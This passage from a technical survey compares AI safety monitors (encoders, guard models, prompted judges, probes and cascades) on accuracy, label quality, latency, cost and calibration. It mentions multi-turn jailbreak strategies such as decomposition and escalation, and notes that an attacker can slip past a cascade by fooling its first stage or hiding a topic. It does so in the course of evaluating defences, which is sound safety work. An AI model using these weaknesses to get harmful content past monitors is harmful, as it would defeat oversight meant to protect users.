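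The rule for choosing uncertain cases, which picks those near the median score, suits the test sets because half of their conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and the rule would send the language model harmless exchanges it doesn't need to check. A deployed cascade would need thresholds on the score itself.

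Minko and colleagues paired their 147-million-parameter encoder with YuFeng-XGuard, the 8-billion-parameter guard model. Any text on which the encoder's confidence fell below a set level was passed to the larger model. They evaluated this cascade on PolyGuard, a multilingual safety test.

| Arrangement | Prompts / responses escalated | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | none | 66.2 | 49.1 |
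| Cascade, escalating below 95% confidence | 43% / 35% | 77.4 | 65.0 |
| Cascade, escalating below 99% confidence | 62% / 58% | 81.1 | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | all | 85.8 | 79.2 |

Even the more cautious cascade had a lower F1 than the guard model alone, although it sent the guard model 58% of the responses. The encoder was at least 99% confident about the other 42%, and accepting its verdicts on them lowered F1 by nine points. A first stage that is often confidently wrong will limit a cascade's performance however good the second stage is. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer difficult texts than this test, so a deployed cascade might send a smaller share to the guard model.

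### Two-stage systems in use

OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which report on the models' abilities and safeguards, describe a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor that uses more compute checks whether the content is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this first tier with their own, which checks for attempted jailbreaks.

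A topic filter has to escalate even harmless conversations about its topic, such as a biology student's homework, so its escalation rate can't fall much below the topic's share of traffic. But to evade it, an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation, not just its purpose.

Anthropic has since extended its design from weapons to cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 (*System Card* dated July 24, 2026) use a probe to screen all traffic and a language-model classifier to judge the conversations it flags. The safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more often done to attack systems.

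A flag at the end of the process can trigger a switch to a weaker model instead of a refusal. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for another Anthropic model, describes classifiers that switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 when they detect cybersecurity work. If the flag is a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in production to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't say whether a language model checks what those probes flag.

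### What the first stage clears

The main objection to cascades is that their recall, r₁ × r₂, can never exceed the recall of the first stage, however good the second stage is. An attacker also has two ways through, because an exchange passes if either stage clears it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues themselves point out that a first stage could look only slightly worse on ordinary test data yet give attackers a large advantage if they can reliably find prompts that it rates as harmless.

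The usual solution is to set the first stage's threshold low. For the cascade of two language models, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. This protects against similar attacks, but a new kind of attack could still score below the threshold.

A second answer is that the monitor that needs less compute may not be weaker, since Anthropic's probe did better on the fixed attacks than the language model it replaced as the first stage. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, citing research in which targeted attacks defeated linear probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial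 service don't have.

If both monitors ran on every exchange, the second could catch harmful exchanges that the first misses, but for Anthropic's system this would take about 18 times as much compute. Sending the second monitor a random sample of the exchanges that the first one cleared would take less, but it works poorly when harm is rare. In the service with a million exchanges, a first stage with 99% recall clears one harmful exchange along with about 950,000 harmless ones, so a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including the harmful one. To find out what the first stage misses, the operator needs people to try to get harmful exchanges past it.

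## Which kind is most accurate on the same data

The scores reported so far come from different test sets, so they can't show which kind of monitor is most accurate. In the largest study to run several kinds on the same texts, the best prompted judges beat two small encoders, and the encoders beat two well-known guard models. But there are good reasons to doubt the study's labels, and much of its ranking depends on how rare harmful texts are in the test set. The study also leaves out activation probes. Google DeepMind has compared probes with prompted judges on the same prompts, but only for requests about cyberattacks.

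### Encoders, guard models and judges on 42,899 exchanges

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC put 9,968 prompts from 14 sources to 16 language models, which produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs. Two guard models (Llama Guard 3 and 4) and five prompted judges voted on whether each response was harmful, and the majority vote became its training label. The team trained two Ettin encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on these labels.

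For the final test, the team took 1,400 new prompts from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, and had four recent models answer them. After dropping failed calls, the team had 42,899 exchanges. Some prompts went to the models directly, and others came at the end of a conversation planned by Claude Haiku. The conversations used three strategies. In decomposition, the user asks four harmless-looking sub-questions and then has the model combine its answers. In escalation, the requests start innocent and gradually become more sensitive. In context manipulation, the harmful request is part of an academic, fictional or professional scenario.

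In the results table, the false-positive rates and the last column are calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming that 4.8% of the exchanges are harmful.

| Monitor | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 if half the exchanges were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Prompted judge | 79.2% | 1.4% | 76.7 | 88 |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Prompted judge | 88.8% | 3.2% | 70.6 | 93 |
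| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Prompted judge | 50.7% | 0.7% | 61.5 | 67 |
| Ettin-150M | Encoder | 57.8% | 2.7% | 54.7 | 72 |
| Ettin-400M | Encoder | 85.4% | 9.9% | 44.9 | 87 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 34.2% | 2.2% | 38.5 | 50 |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Prompted judge | 99.4% | 21.4% | 31.9 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 44.7% | 7.3% | 30.9 | 59 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Prompted judge | 90.0% | 21.8% | 28.9 | 85 |

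Some of these results don't depend on how an operator weighs misses against false alarms. Ettin-150M caught more harm than Llama Guard 3 with fewer false alarms. It also caught 24 percentage points more harm than Llama Guard 4, though with half a percentage point more false alarms. The AILuminate judge beat Ettin-150M on both measures, and the SorryBench judge beat Ettin-400M on both.

The encoders' F1 lead over the Claude and StrongReject judges is less meaningful. Those two judges flagged about a fifth of the harmless exchanges, which lowers F1 sharply when only one exchange in twenty is harmful. If half the exchanges were harmful and recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, the Claude judge would rise from seventh place to second by F1, and Ettin-400M would overtake Ettin-150M.

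Ettin-150M missed 42% of the harmful exchanges, and about half of its flags were false alarms. Ettin-400M missed only 15%, but 70% of its flags were false alarms. Most of this difference seems to come from the thresholds, which Jeon and colleagues had chosen on separate validation data, rather than from the larger model's extra capacity. The two models ranked the exchanges about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.939 for Ettin-150M and 0.929 for Ettin-400M. An operator who wanted higher recall could probably get it by lowering the smaller model's threshold.

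### Results on multi-turn conversations

The encoders received only the final question and response, even when the attack took several turns. The table gives recall for each way of asking.

| Monitor | Single prompt | Decomposition | Escalation | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 69.5% | 49.4% | 66.8% | 60.7% |
| Ettin-400M | 86.8% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.2% | 32.9% | 25.2% | 36.8% |
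| SorryBench judge | 90.7% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 91.9% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that encoders do worst on decomposition attacks because they are not given the earlier turns. This fits Ettin-150M, which missed half of those attacks, but Ettin-400M had its highest recall on them. This may be because the last step of the attack gathers the separate answers into a single response, which puts the harm in the text the encoder classifies. A monitor that has to stop the attack before the last step would not have that combined response to classify.

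### What the test labels describe

According to the paper, the test labels come from the two benchmarks and describe the prompts, and nobody labelled the responses. The reported results contradict this. The harmful exchanges that a monitor catches can be counted either as a share of its flags or as a share of all harmful exchanges, so

share harmful = share flagged × precision / recall.

For the Claude judge, this gives 25.1% × 0.190 / 0.994 = 4.8%, and the other monitors give between 4.3% and 4.8%. But half of JailbreakBench's 200 prompts are harmful, and those 100 alone make up 7% of the 1,400. AILuminate's prompts, which are meant to provoke unsafe answers, should push the harmful share far higher. A figure near 5% makes sense only if the labels describe the responses, not the prompts, since recent models refuse most harmful requests.

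If so, it matters who or what judged the responses, and the paper doesn't describe any judging. AILuminate supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts. If the labels for those prompts also came from a judge that followed AILuminate's method, the AILuminate judge would come first partly because it was being compared with a very similar judge.

The encoders had advantages too. Their training data included all four ways of asking, and it included answers from two of the four models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Llama Guard models had no such training, so their lower scores show that specialised training helped, but not that encoders are inherently better at the task.

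Jeon and colleagues also report results on a "high-confidence" subset of exchanges on which the judges largely agreed. An exchange counts as safe only if all seven judges labeled it safe, and as harmful only if at least five labeled it harmful. A judge on the panel can't have a false positive on this subset, because labeling an exchange harmful removes it from the safe group. The judges therefore have perfect precision because of the selection rule, and their scores measure agreement with a panel they belong to. The encoders weren't on the panel, so they could still have false positives.

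The encoders' F1 on this subset was much higher, and Jeon and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their architecture does. But removing contested exchanges also removes the hardest ones, so scores would rise even if every label were correct. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Ettin-400M has an F1 of 89.4 in the text, but in the table a version apparently trained on filtered labels has 90.0 and one trained on all the labels has 85.1. Filtering the training labels lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.984, so it seems to have moved the operating point without making the model better at separating harmful responses from safe ones.

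### How much the judges agree

On the training data, the seven judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each judge flags 15% of responses. Two judges flagging at random would agree on 74.5% of them (0.15² + 0.85²), so a kappa of 0.23 would mean agreement on about 80%. That figure would be high mainly because both judges would call most responses safe even if they flagged at random.

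The judges' disagreement seems to have depended more on what they were asked to assess than on which model they ran on. StrongReject, for example, scores how far a response complies with a request, and Llama Guard checks it against a list of harm categories. The Claude and StrongReject judges both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had a pairwise kappa of only 0.03, while the SorryBench and AILuminate judges ran on models from different companies and reached 0.67. The majority label therefore depends partly on how many judges of each type are on the panel. Agreement was lowest on decomposition attacks, at 0.10, so the training labels are least reliable there.

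Agreement among the judges wouldn't prove them right, either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found the judges only slightly more accurate than chance. The sample contained only responses that another judge had flagged, so it left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

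Small changes in wording can also alter a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting a policy without changing its content reversed up to 9.1% of judges' verdicts on AI agents, beyond the normal variation between runs. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing features such as the style of the responses raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two monitors may therefore come from the judge that supplied the labels.

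### Fourteen open monitors on 79,331 prompts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 public monitors on prompts from four datasets, and 54.7% of the prompts counted as unsafe. They rank the monitors by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. The table shows ten of the monitors, with false-positive rates calculated from the reported results.

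| Monitor | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% | 76.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33% | 73.4 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 25% | 72.6 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 24% | 69.3 |
| EthicalEye | Encoder | 60.3% | 36% | 63.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 51.1% | 22% | 60.4 |
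| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% | 58.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% | 38.0 |

Ranking by recall rewards monitors that flag a lot. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe prompts, partly because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Nemotron came first on F1 and on plain accuracy, where Qwen3Guard was fifth. A monitor that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 70.7, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 monitors.

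The labels come mostly from another automatic classifier. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web, supplied 85% of the prompts and all of the safe ones. Harsh and colleagues called a snippet unsafe if its highest toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service, was above 0.5. They report that the ranking is stable when this cut-off changes, which is true at the top of the recall ranking but not for F1. Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 with a cut-off of 0.4 and is tenth with a cut-off of 0.7, although its verdicts are the same.

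A toxicity score mainly reflects offensive language, so it can miss a harmful request that is politely worded. EthicalEye, an encoder trained to detect toxic language, caught 71% of the unsafe snippets but only 7% of the requests from HarmBench. WildGuard caught 67% of the snippets and 100% of the requests. The three encoders in the study were trained to detect toxicity, hate speech or impoliteness, so their low overall scores are weak evidence about encoders trained for AI safety, such as LeanGuard.

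Harsh and colleagues also conclude that a monitor's size does not predict its performance, because the correlation between size and recall was only 0.21. But they tested only 14 monitors, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and 0.7. The monitors also differ in training data and in how readily they flag output, and either difference could hide an effect of size.

Comparisons within one family remove some of these differences, but their results are mixed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ran 15 guards on the same tests, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beat the 0.6-billion-parameter version on every accuracy measure. But Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on most of those measures. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests monitors on images and audio as well as text, larger models generally did better. Size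 may well help when other things are equal, but it is a poor guide for choosing between monitors from different developers.

### Why published rankings conflict

Llama Guard 4's F1 score depends heavily on the test. It was 38.5 in the PwC study and 46.8 in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues, who built REALGUARD, reported 65.5 on requests, and Zaratiana and colleagues reported 82.5 on prompts.

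Part of the gap comes from differences in base rate and in how the studies weight their test sets. At a base rate of 50%, Llama Guard 4's recall and false-positive rate in the PwC study would give an F1 of 50 instead of 38.5. Zaratiana and colleagues give five test sets equal weight. Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0 and 97.2 on the two that contain only harmful prompts, and averaged 72.4 on the other three. Liu, Li and colleagues weight each test set by its size, so small sets of blatant requests have little effect on the overall score.

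Different definitions of harm explain more of the conflict. *Poly-Guard* (2025) built test sets from written rules, including the EU AI Act. On the EU AI Act set, the average F1 was 0.2 for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and 50.8 for LLM Guard, an open-source tool. A service built to detect violence or hate speech can't be expected to flag a request for an unlawful social-scoring system, so its low score reflects its purpose more than its quality.

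The kind of error a monitor tends to make can depend on the test. ShieldGemma had much higher precision than recall in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, but the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision in *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and responses of reasoning models.

A monitor has an advantage when its training data resembles the test data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training set and included WildGuard's test set in their comparison. The test items were not in the training data, but they share its style and labelling rules. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the most accurate guard on public prompts was not the most accurate on newly written ones.

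The choice of threshold can also change how monitors rank, even when they return only words. In Liu, Li and colleagues' results for requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 83.7 in loose mode, ahead of all 13 monitors from other developers. In strict mode it scored 76.5, ahead of only two of them, the Llama Guards. On responses, it scored higher in strict mode (81.3) than in loose mode (79.1).

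Some published tables also reuse scores from earlier reports. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes its scores for WildGuard and ShieldGemma from Qwen's report on Qwen3Guard. The same numbers appear in Zaratiana and colleagues' table, including 64.2 for WildGuard on SafeRLHF responses, far below the 92.0 that Stepanov and Smechov measured. So three tables that agree on a rival model's score may contain only one measurement, and a difference in the test split or the definition of F1 can carry over into each new comparison.

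### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Several studies get part of this right. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran every monitor on the same 7,232 prompts, published the instructions each one received and gave three test sets equal weight. NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested, was a partner in the project. But the test covers only prompts, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that responses are harder to judge than prompts on all three benchmarks that label both. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reuses a published score only if the task, test split, positive class and definition of F1 all match, and otherwise leaves the cell blank. However, it uses a different threshold for each benchmark to turn a continuous risk score into a verdict.

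A fair comparison would test every monitor on the same exchanges, including earlier turns, under one written policy. People would label the responses under that policy without seeing any monitor's verdict. If a judge supplied the labels instead, the comparison would have to exclude that judge and any monitor trained on its verdicts. The testers would give the policy to every monitor that can read one. They would train encoders and guard models on the same examples, and report monitors used without that training separately. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the architecture or from training on similar data. Alderete and colleagues' comparison of matched Ettin models comes close to this design for encoders and decoders.

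The testers would also set each threshold on separate harmless exchanges, so that every monitor had the same false-positive rate, and then compare recall. This would remove the effect of the base rate, which changed the PwC ranking, and would make the comparison between Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M fair. If a judge returns only a word, its threshold can't be adjusted, so the testers would have to match the other monitors to its false-positive rate. To include probes, they would need to generate the responses with a model whose activations they can record.

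## What each monitor costs in time and money

Operators often choose an encoder or a probe for its low cost, even when a prompted judge is more accurate. In published timings, small encoders are 3 to 187 times as fast as guard models, depending on the hardware, the software and how much text the guard model generates. A probe adds almost no cost if the operator already runs the monitored model. Labelling and retraining can cost more than running the monitor.

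### Where the time goes

An encoder reads the text in one pass. The GPU handles all the tokens at once, so processing time grows more slowly than the length of the text. On an A100 GPU, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds (ms) for GLiGuard on a 64-token text and 73 ms on a 1,024-token text.

A generative monitor also reads its input in one parallel pass, but then writes its verdict one token at a time:

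latency ≈ reading time + output tokens × time per output token.

Each output token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to read all the model's weights again for every token. On the same A100, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 ms for 64 tokens of input and 486 ms for 1,024, because most of the time went into writing the verdict, which averaged about 12 tokens in tests by Liu, Li and colleagues. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 ms on the 64-token input because it writes a single word, "yes" or "no".

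A linear probe computes only one weighted sum per token. Attention pooling seems to need more, since every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that a running update gives the same answer. If the new token has score s and attention value a = q·x, the probe computes

Z_new = Z + e^a and A_new = A + (e^a / Z_new) × (s − A),

where A is the weighted average so far and Z is the sum of the weights. The probe stores two numbers for each set of attention weights, and the work per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

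### Latency, throughput and the slowest cases

Latency is the time a monitor takes to return a verdict on one exchange, and throughput is the number of exchanges it handles per second. Processing exchanges in batches raises throughput, but no verdict is available until the whole batch is finished. Qwen3Guard handled 2.5 texts per second one at a time and 14 per second in batches of eight. In batches, it used 71 ms of machine time per text, but each verdict took about 570 ms.

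Papers sometimes report machine time per text as latency. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon and colleagues timed three monitors on 100 conversations, using a machine with eight V100 GPUs.

| Monitor | One at a time: median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Batches of eight: median | Throughput in batches of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 15.7 ms | 17.1 ms | 17.5 ms | 3.6 ms | 245 per second |
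| Ettin-400M | 19.7 ms | 21.7 ms | 24.0 ms | 9.4 ms | 101 per second |
| Llama Guard 4 | 917 ms | 1,197 ms | 1,355 ms | 718 ms | 1.3 per second |

Ettin-150M's figure of 3.6 ms must be the time for a batch of eight divided by eight, because finishing the whole batch in 3.6 ms would mean handling over 2,200 conversations per second, and it handled 245. A conversation in the batch therefore waited about 29 ms, compared with nearly six seconds for Llama Guard 4.

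The median also doesn't show tail latency, the time taken by the slowest checks. The slowest 1% of Llama Guard 4 checks took more than 1,355 ms, about 48% above its median. For Ettin-150M, the 99th percentile was 12% above the median. With only 100 conversations, these percentiles depend on one or two of them. Tail latency matters most when a task needs many checks. If a monitor checks 50 actions by an agent, there is a 39% chance that at least one check will be among the slowest 1%.

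### Two speeds for the same guard model

Liu, Li and colleagues timed Llama Guard 4 at 62 ms per input in batches of eight, almost 12 times faster than the 718 ms that Jeon and colleagues measured. Both figures appear to be machine time per text. Liu, Li and colleagues' figure for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, 64 ms, is close to the 71 ms implied by its throughput on the A100. Several other differences could explain the gap:

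- **Hardware.** The V100 dates from 2017. Liu, Li and colleagues trained their models in a number format that the V100 doesn't support in hardware, so they probably used newer GPUs for the timings too.
- **Length.** Jeon and colleagues timed conversations from a red-teaming dataset, while Liu, Li and colleagues used benchmark prompts and responses, which are mostly short.
- **Software.** Batches of eight raised Llama Guard 4's throughput by only 19% on the V100s, whereas they raised Qwen3Guard's more than fivefold on the A100. Either long conversations already kept the V100s busy, or the software handled batches badly.

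The setup can change a guard model's speed by as much as the choice of monitor does. Jeon and colleagues report that Ettin-150M had 187 times the throughput of Llama Guard 4 in batches of eight, and 58 times when processing one conversation at a time. Dividing Liu, Li and colleagues' 62 ms by Ettin's 3.6 ms would give a ratio of 17, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because newer GPUs would speed up Ettin too.

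### What "16 times faster" compares

Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard has up to 16 times the throughput of guard models and up to 17 times lower latency. The latency figure compares it with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on a text of 64 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the ratio falls to 6.6. On the 64-token text, the ratio is only 3.3 against ShieldGemma, which is more than three times larger than Qwen3Guard but writes only one word. Much of the 17-fold difference therefore comes from Qwen3Guard's longer verdict.

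The software probably inflated the ratio too. The team ran the guard models with a general-purpose library, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421 ms, almost as long as the version twice its size. If arithmetic or memory had been the main limit on speed, the smaller model should have been much faster. Most of the 421 ms was probably a fixed overhead for each output token, which software built for serving language models can reduce.

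The smaller model's throughput also looks wrong. It stays at about 2.3 texts per second at every batch size, so in large batches the 4-billion-parameter model appears far slower than the 8-billion-parameter one. The team may have counted batches instead of texts. If so, the throughput at batch size 8 would be about 19 texts per second, or 53 ms per text, which almost matches the 54 ms that Liu, Li and colleagues measured.

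Monitors that write out their reasoning take longer because they produce more output tokens. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which writes about 285 tokens, took 792 ms per input in batches of eight. REALGUARD, which replaces the written steps with latent ones, took 57 ms. The same model trained to give only labels took 68 ms, so almost all of the time saved came from not writing the reasoning. A monitor can also save this time by writing its verdict first. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in 34 ms and needs another 1,159 ms only if someone asks for an explanation. REALGUARD's separate explanation model adds 245 ms.

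### Operations per token

Counting arithmetic operations avoids differences in hardware and software. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A linear probe that takes d activations from each of L layers needs 2Ld. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

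A probe that reads all 5,376 activations in each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers needs about 667,000 operations per token, which is negligible next to the 54 billion that the model itself uses. A separate encoder with 150 million parameters needs about 0.3 billion, several hundred times as many as the probe. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 12,000 times as many as the probe.

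These counts measure computation, not waiting time. They leave out the extra computation that attention requires on long texts and don't reflect that output tokens take longer than input tokens.

### The price of a million exchanges

The table shows the estimated cost of checking a million exchanges. The first three rows use Jeon and colleagues' throughput in batches of eight and the $22.03 an hour they give for their machine. The other rows use the model prices they list, with an assumed 1,000 input tokens, including the policy, and 100 output tokens per check.

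| Monitor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | $25 |
| Ettin-400M | $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | $4,700 |
| Judge on GPT-4o-mini | $210 |
| Judge on Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1,500 |
| Judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $4,500 |

A guard model can cost more than a prompted judge. On this old and expensive machine, Llama Guard 4 would cost more than a judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a faster setup could make it cheaper. The encoders would cost even less if they needed only one of the eight GPUs. Jeon and colleagues also suggest running the encoders on an ordinary processor at $0.25 an hour, but timed them only on GPUs.

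A longer policy makes every exchange more expensive to judge. At Claude Haiku 4.5's listed price, 2,000 more tokens of policy would add $2,000 per million exchanges, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

### Costs the ratios leave out

An encoder's savings must first cover the cost of its training labels. The labels for the two Ettin encoders took about 3.9 million verdicts from seven judges. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the five prompted judges alone would cost about $4,800. That excludes the cost of running the two guard models and of producing the responses, and a single decomposition attack took six model calls. Ettin-150M saves about $1,475 per million exchanges compared with a judge on Claude Haiku 4.5, so it would recover the $4,800 after about 3.3 million exchanges. A service with a million exchanges a day would reach that number in four days, but a company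 with 5,000 a day would need almost two years. A change of policy could make some or all of the labels obsolete before then.

Training a guard model also takes time and money. One training run of the 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD took 30 hours on four GPUs, not counting the search for good settings or the preparation of its example explanations. A prompted judge requires none of this work, but its operator still needs labelled examples to test it.

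A probe can learn from fewer examples, but those examples may be expensive to produce. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 examples, and cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts and labelled them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. Labels from their synthetic-data process worked about as well, so the large classifier wasn't essential.

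Long texts make probe training much more expensive. A million-token prompt, with 5,376 two-byte activations per token, takes up about 11 gigabytes for a single layer. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long prompts into chip memory and had to keep moving data in and out, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The attention probe they trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%. Their rolling-window probe, trained only on short prompts, avoided the extra cost and came close, at 2.64%, because it pooled activations better.

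Each new version of the watched model requires retraining and retesting the probe. An outside company without access to the watched model's activations could run the text through an open model and probe that instead. Using Gemma 3 27B for this would cost more than running Llama Guard 4, the guard model the probe was meant to replace, because each token would take 54 billion operations, more than twice as many as Llama Guard 4 needs.

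### When a delay matters

Latency matters most when a monitor has to stop a reply that the user is already reading. If the monitored model writes 50 tokens per second, about 46 more tokens reach the user during a 917 ms check, and fewer than one during a 16 ms check. The system can hold text back until the check finishes, but this makes the user wait longer for the reply.

Some monitors also need less computation than others to check a reply repeatedly as it is written. A probe only has to update its running score. A generative monitor can store its computations for earlier tokens and process only the new ones. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to check replies as the model writes them. An encoder has to reread the whole reply at each check, because each new token changes its representation of all the earlier ones. If it checks a 1,000-token reply after every 100 tokens, it processes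 5,500 tokens in total.

The system can check a prompt while the model starts generating, and hold back the first words until the verdict arrives. The user then notices a delay only if the check takes longer than the model needs to begin its reply. Where the monitor runs can affect this delay more than its size does. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts the network delay of cloud moderation services at 100 to 300 ms. The paper's own prompt filter, built on a 33-million-parameter model that runs locally, takes 37.6 ms in total.

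Slower checks are often acceptable for agents. A one-second delay before an agent sends an email or transfers money is worthwhile if the action can't be undone.

Latency hardly matters when the monitor only selects exchanges for people to review later. The operator can use large batches, written reasoning or several answers per exchange, and pays only for the computing time. At the speed Jeon and colleagues measured, Llama Guard 4 would need about nine days to check a million exchanges on one machine, but nine machines could finish in about a day for the same total price.

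## How far a monitor's scores can be trusted at a strict threshold

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor also misses more harmful exchanges. How much recall remains depends on how reliably the monitor scores harmful exchanges above harmless ones, and not on its calibration (whether exchanges scored 0.9 are harmful nine times in ten). Two monitors with almost the same F1 can differ fourfold in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and monitors that reason before giving a verdict usually have lower recall at that rate. A threshold chosen on one kind of text often gives a different false-positive rate on another.

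### Calibration and ranking

A monitor can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. If 5% of exchanges are harmful, a monitor that scores every exchange at 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A monitor that scores every harmful exchange at 0.52 and every harmless one at 0.51 ranks them perfectly, but its scores are poor probabilities.

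The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the monitor gave to the verdict it chose. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The table works this out for 1,000 verdicts.

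| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 0.5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 2.0 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 7.0 points |

The ECE is 9.5%. This monitor is overconfident in every bin, and most of the error comes from verdicts it gave with near certainty.

A low ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. In the service with a million exchanges, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% makes about 10,000 flags, of which fewer than 1% are right. If it assigned each flag 90% confidence, the flags would add only 0.9 percentage points to its ECE, because they are only about 1% of the traffic.

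High accuracy alone can produce a low ECE. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports an ECE of 1.12% for a 322-million-parameter encoder on 607 Chinese prompts, many of them legitimate legal questions that contain alarming words. A classifier based on word frequencies had an ECE of 13.11%. But the encoder classified 98.85% of the prompts correctly, so an equally accurate monitor that was always 100% confident would have had an ECE of 1.15%.

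### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing a monitor's logit z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With T = 2, a logit of 4 gives 88% instead of 98%, and a logit of 2 gives 73% instead of 88%. Developers choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because the exchanges stay in the same order. An operator who used to flag everything above 98% can, for example, lower the threshold to 88% and flag the same exchanges. Scaling matters more when an operator combines monitors, because halving one monitor's logits before averaging them with another's halves the first monitor's influence, which can change the order.

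A different base rate also breaks calibration without affecting the order. If a monitor is calibrated on data that is half harmful, the correct logit at a base rate of π is

z + log(π / (1 − π)).

When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the second term is about −9.2, and a score of 90% corresponds to a 0.09% chance of harm. The adjustment does not change how the exchange ranks against others.

### How well calibrated guard models are

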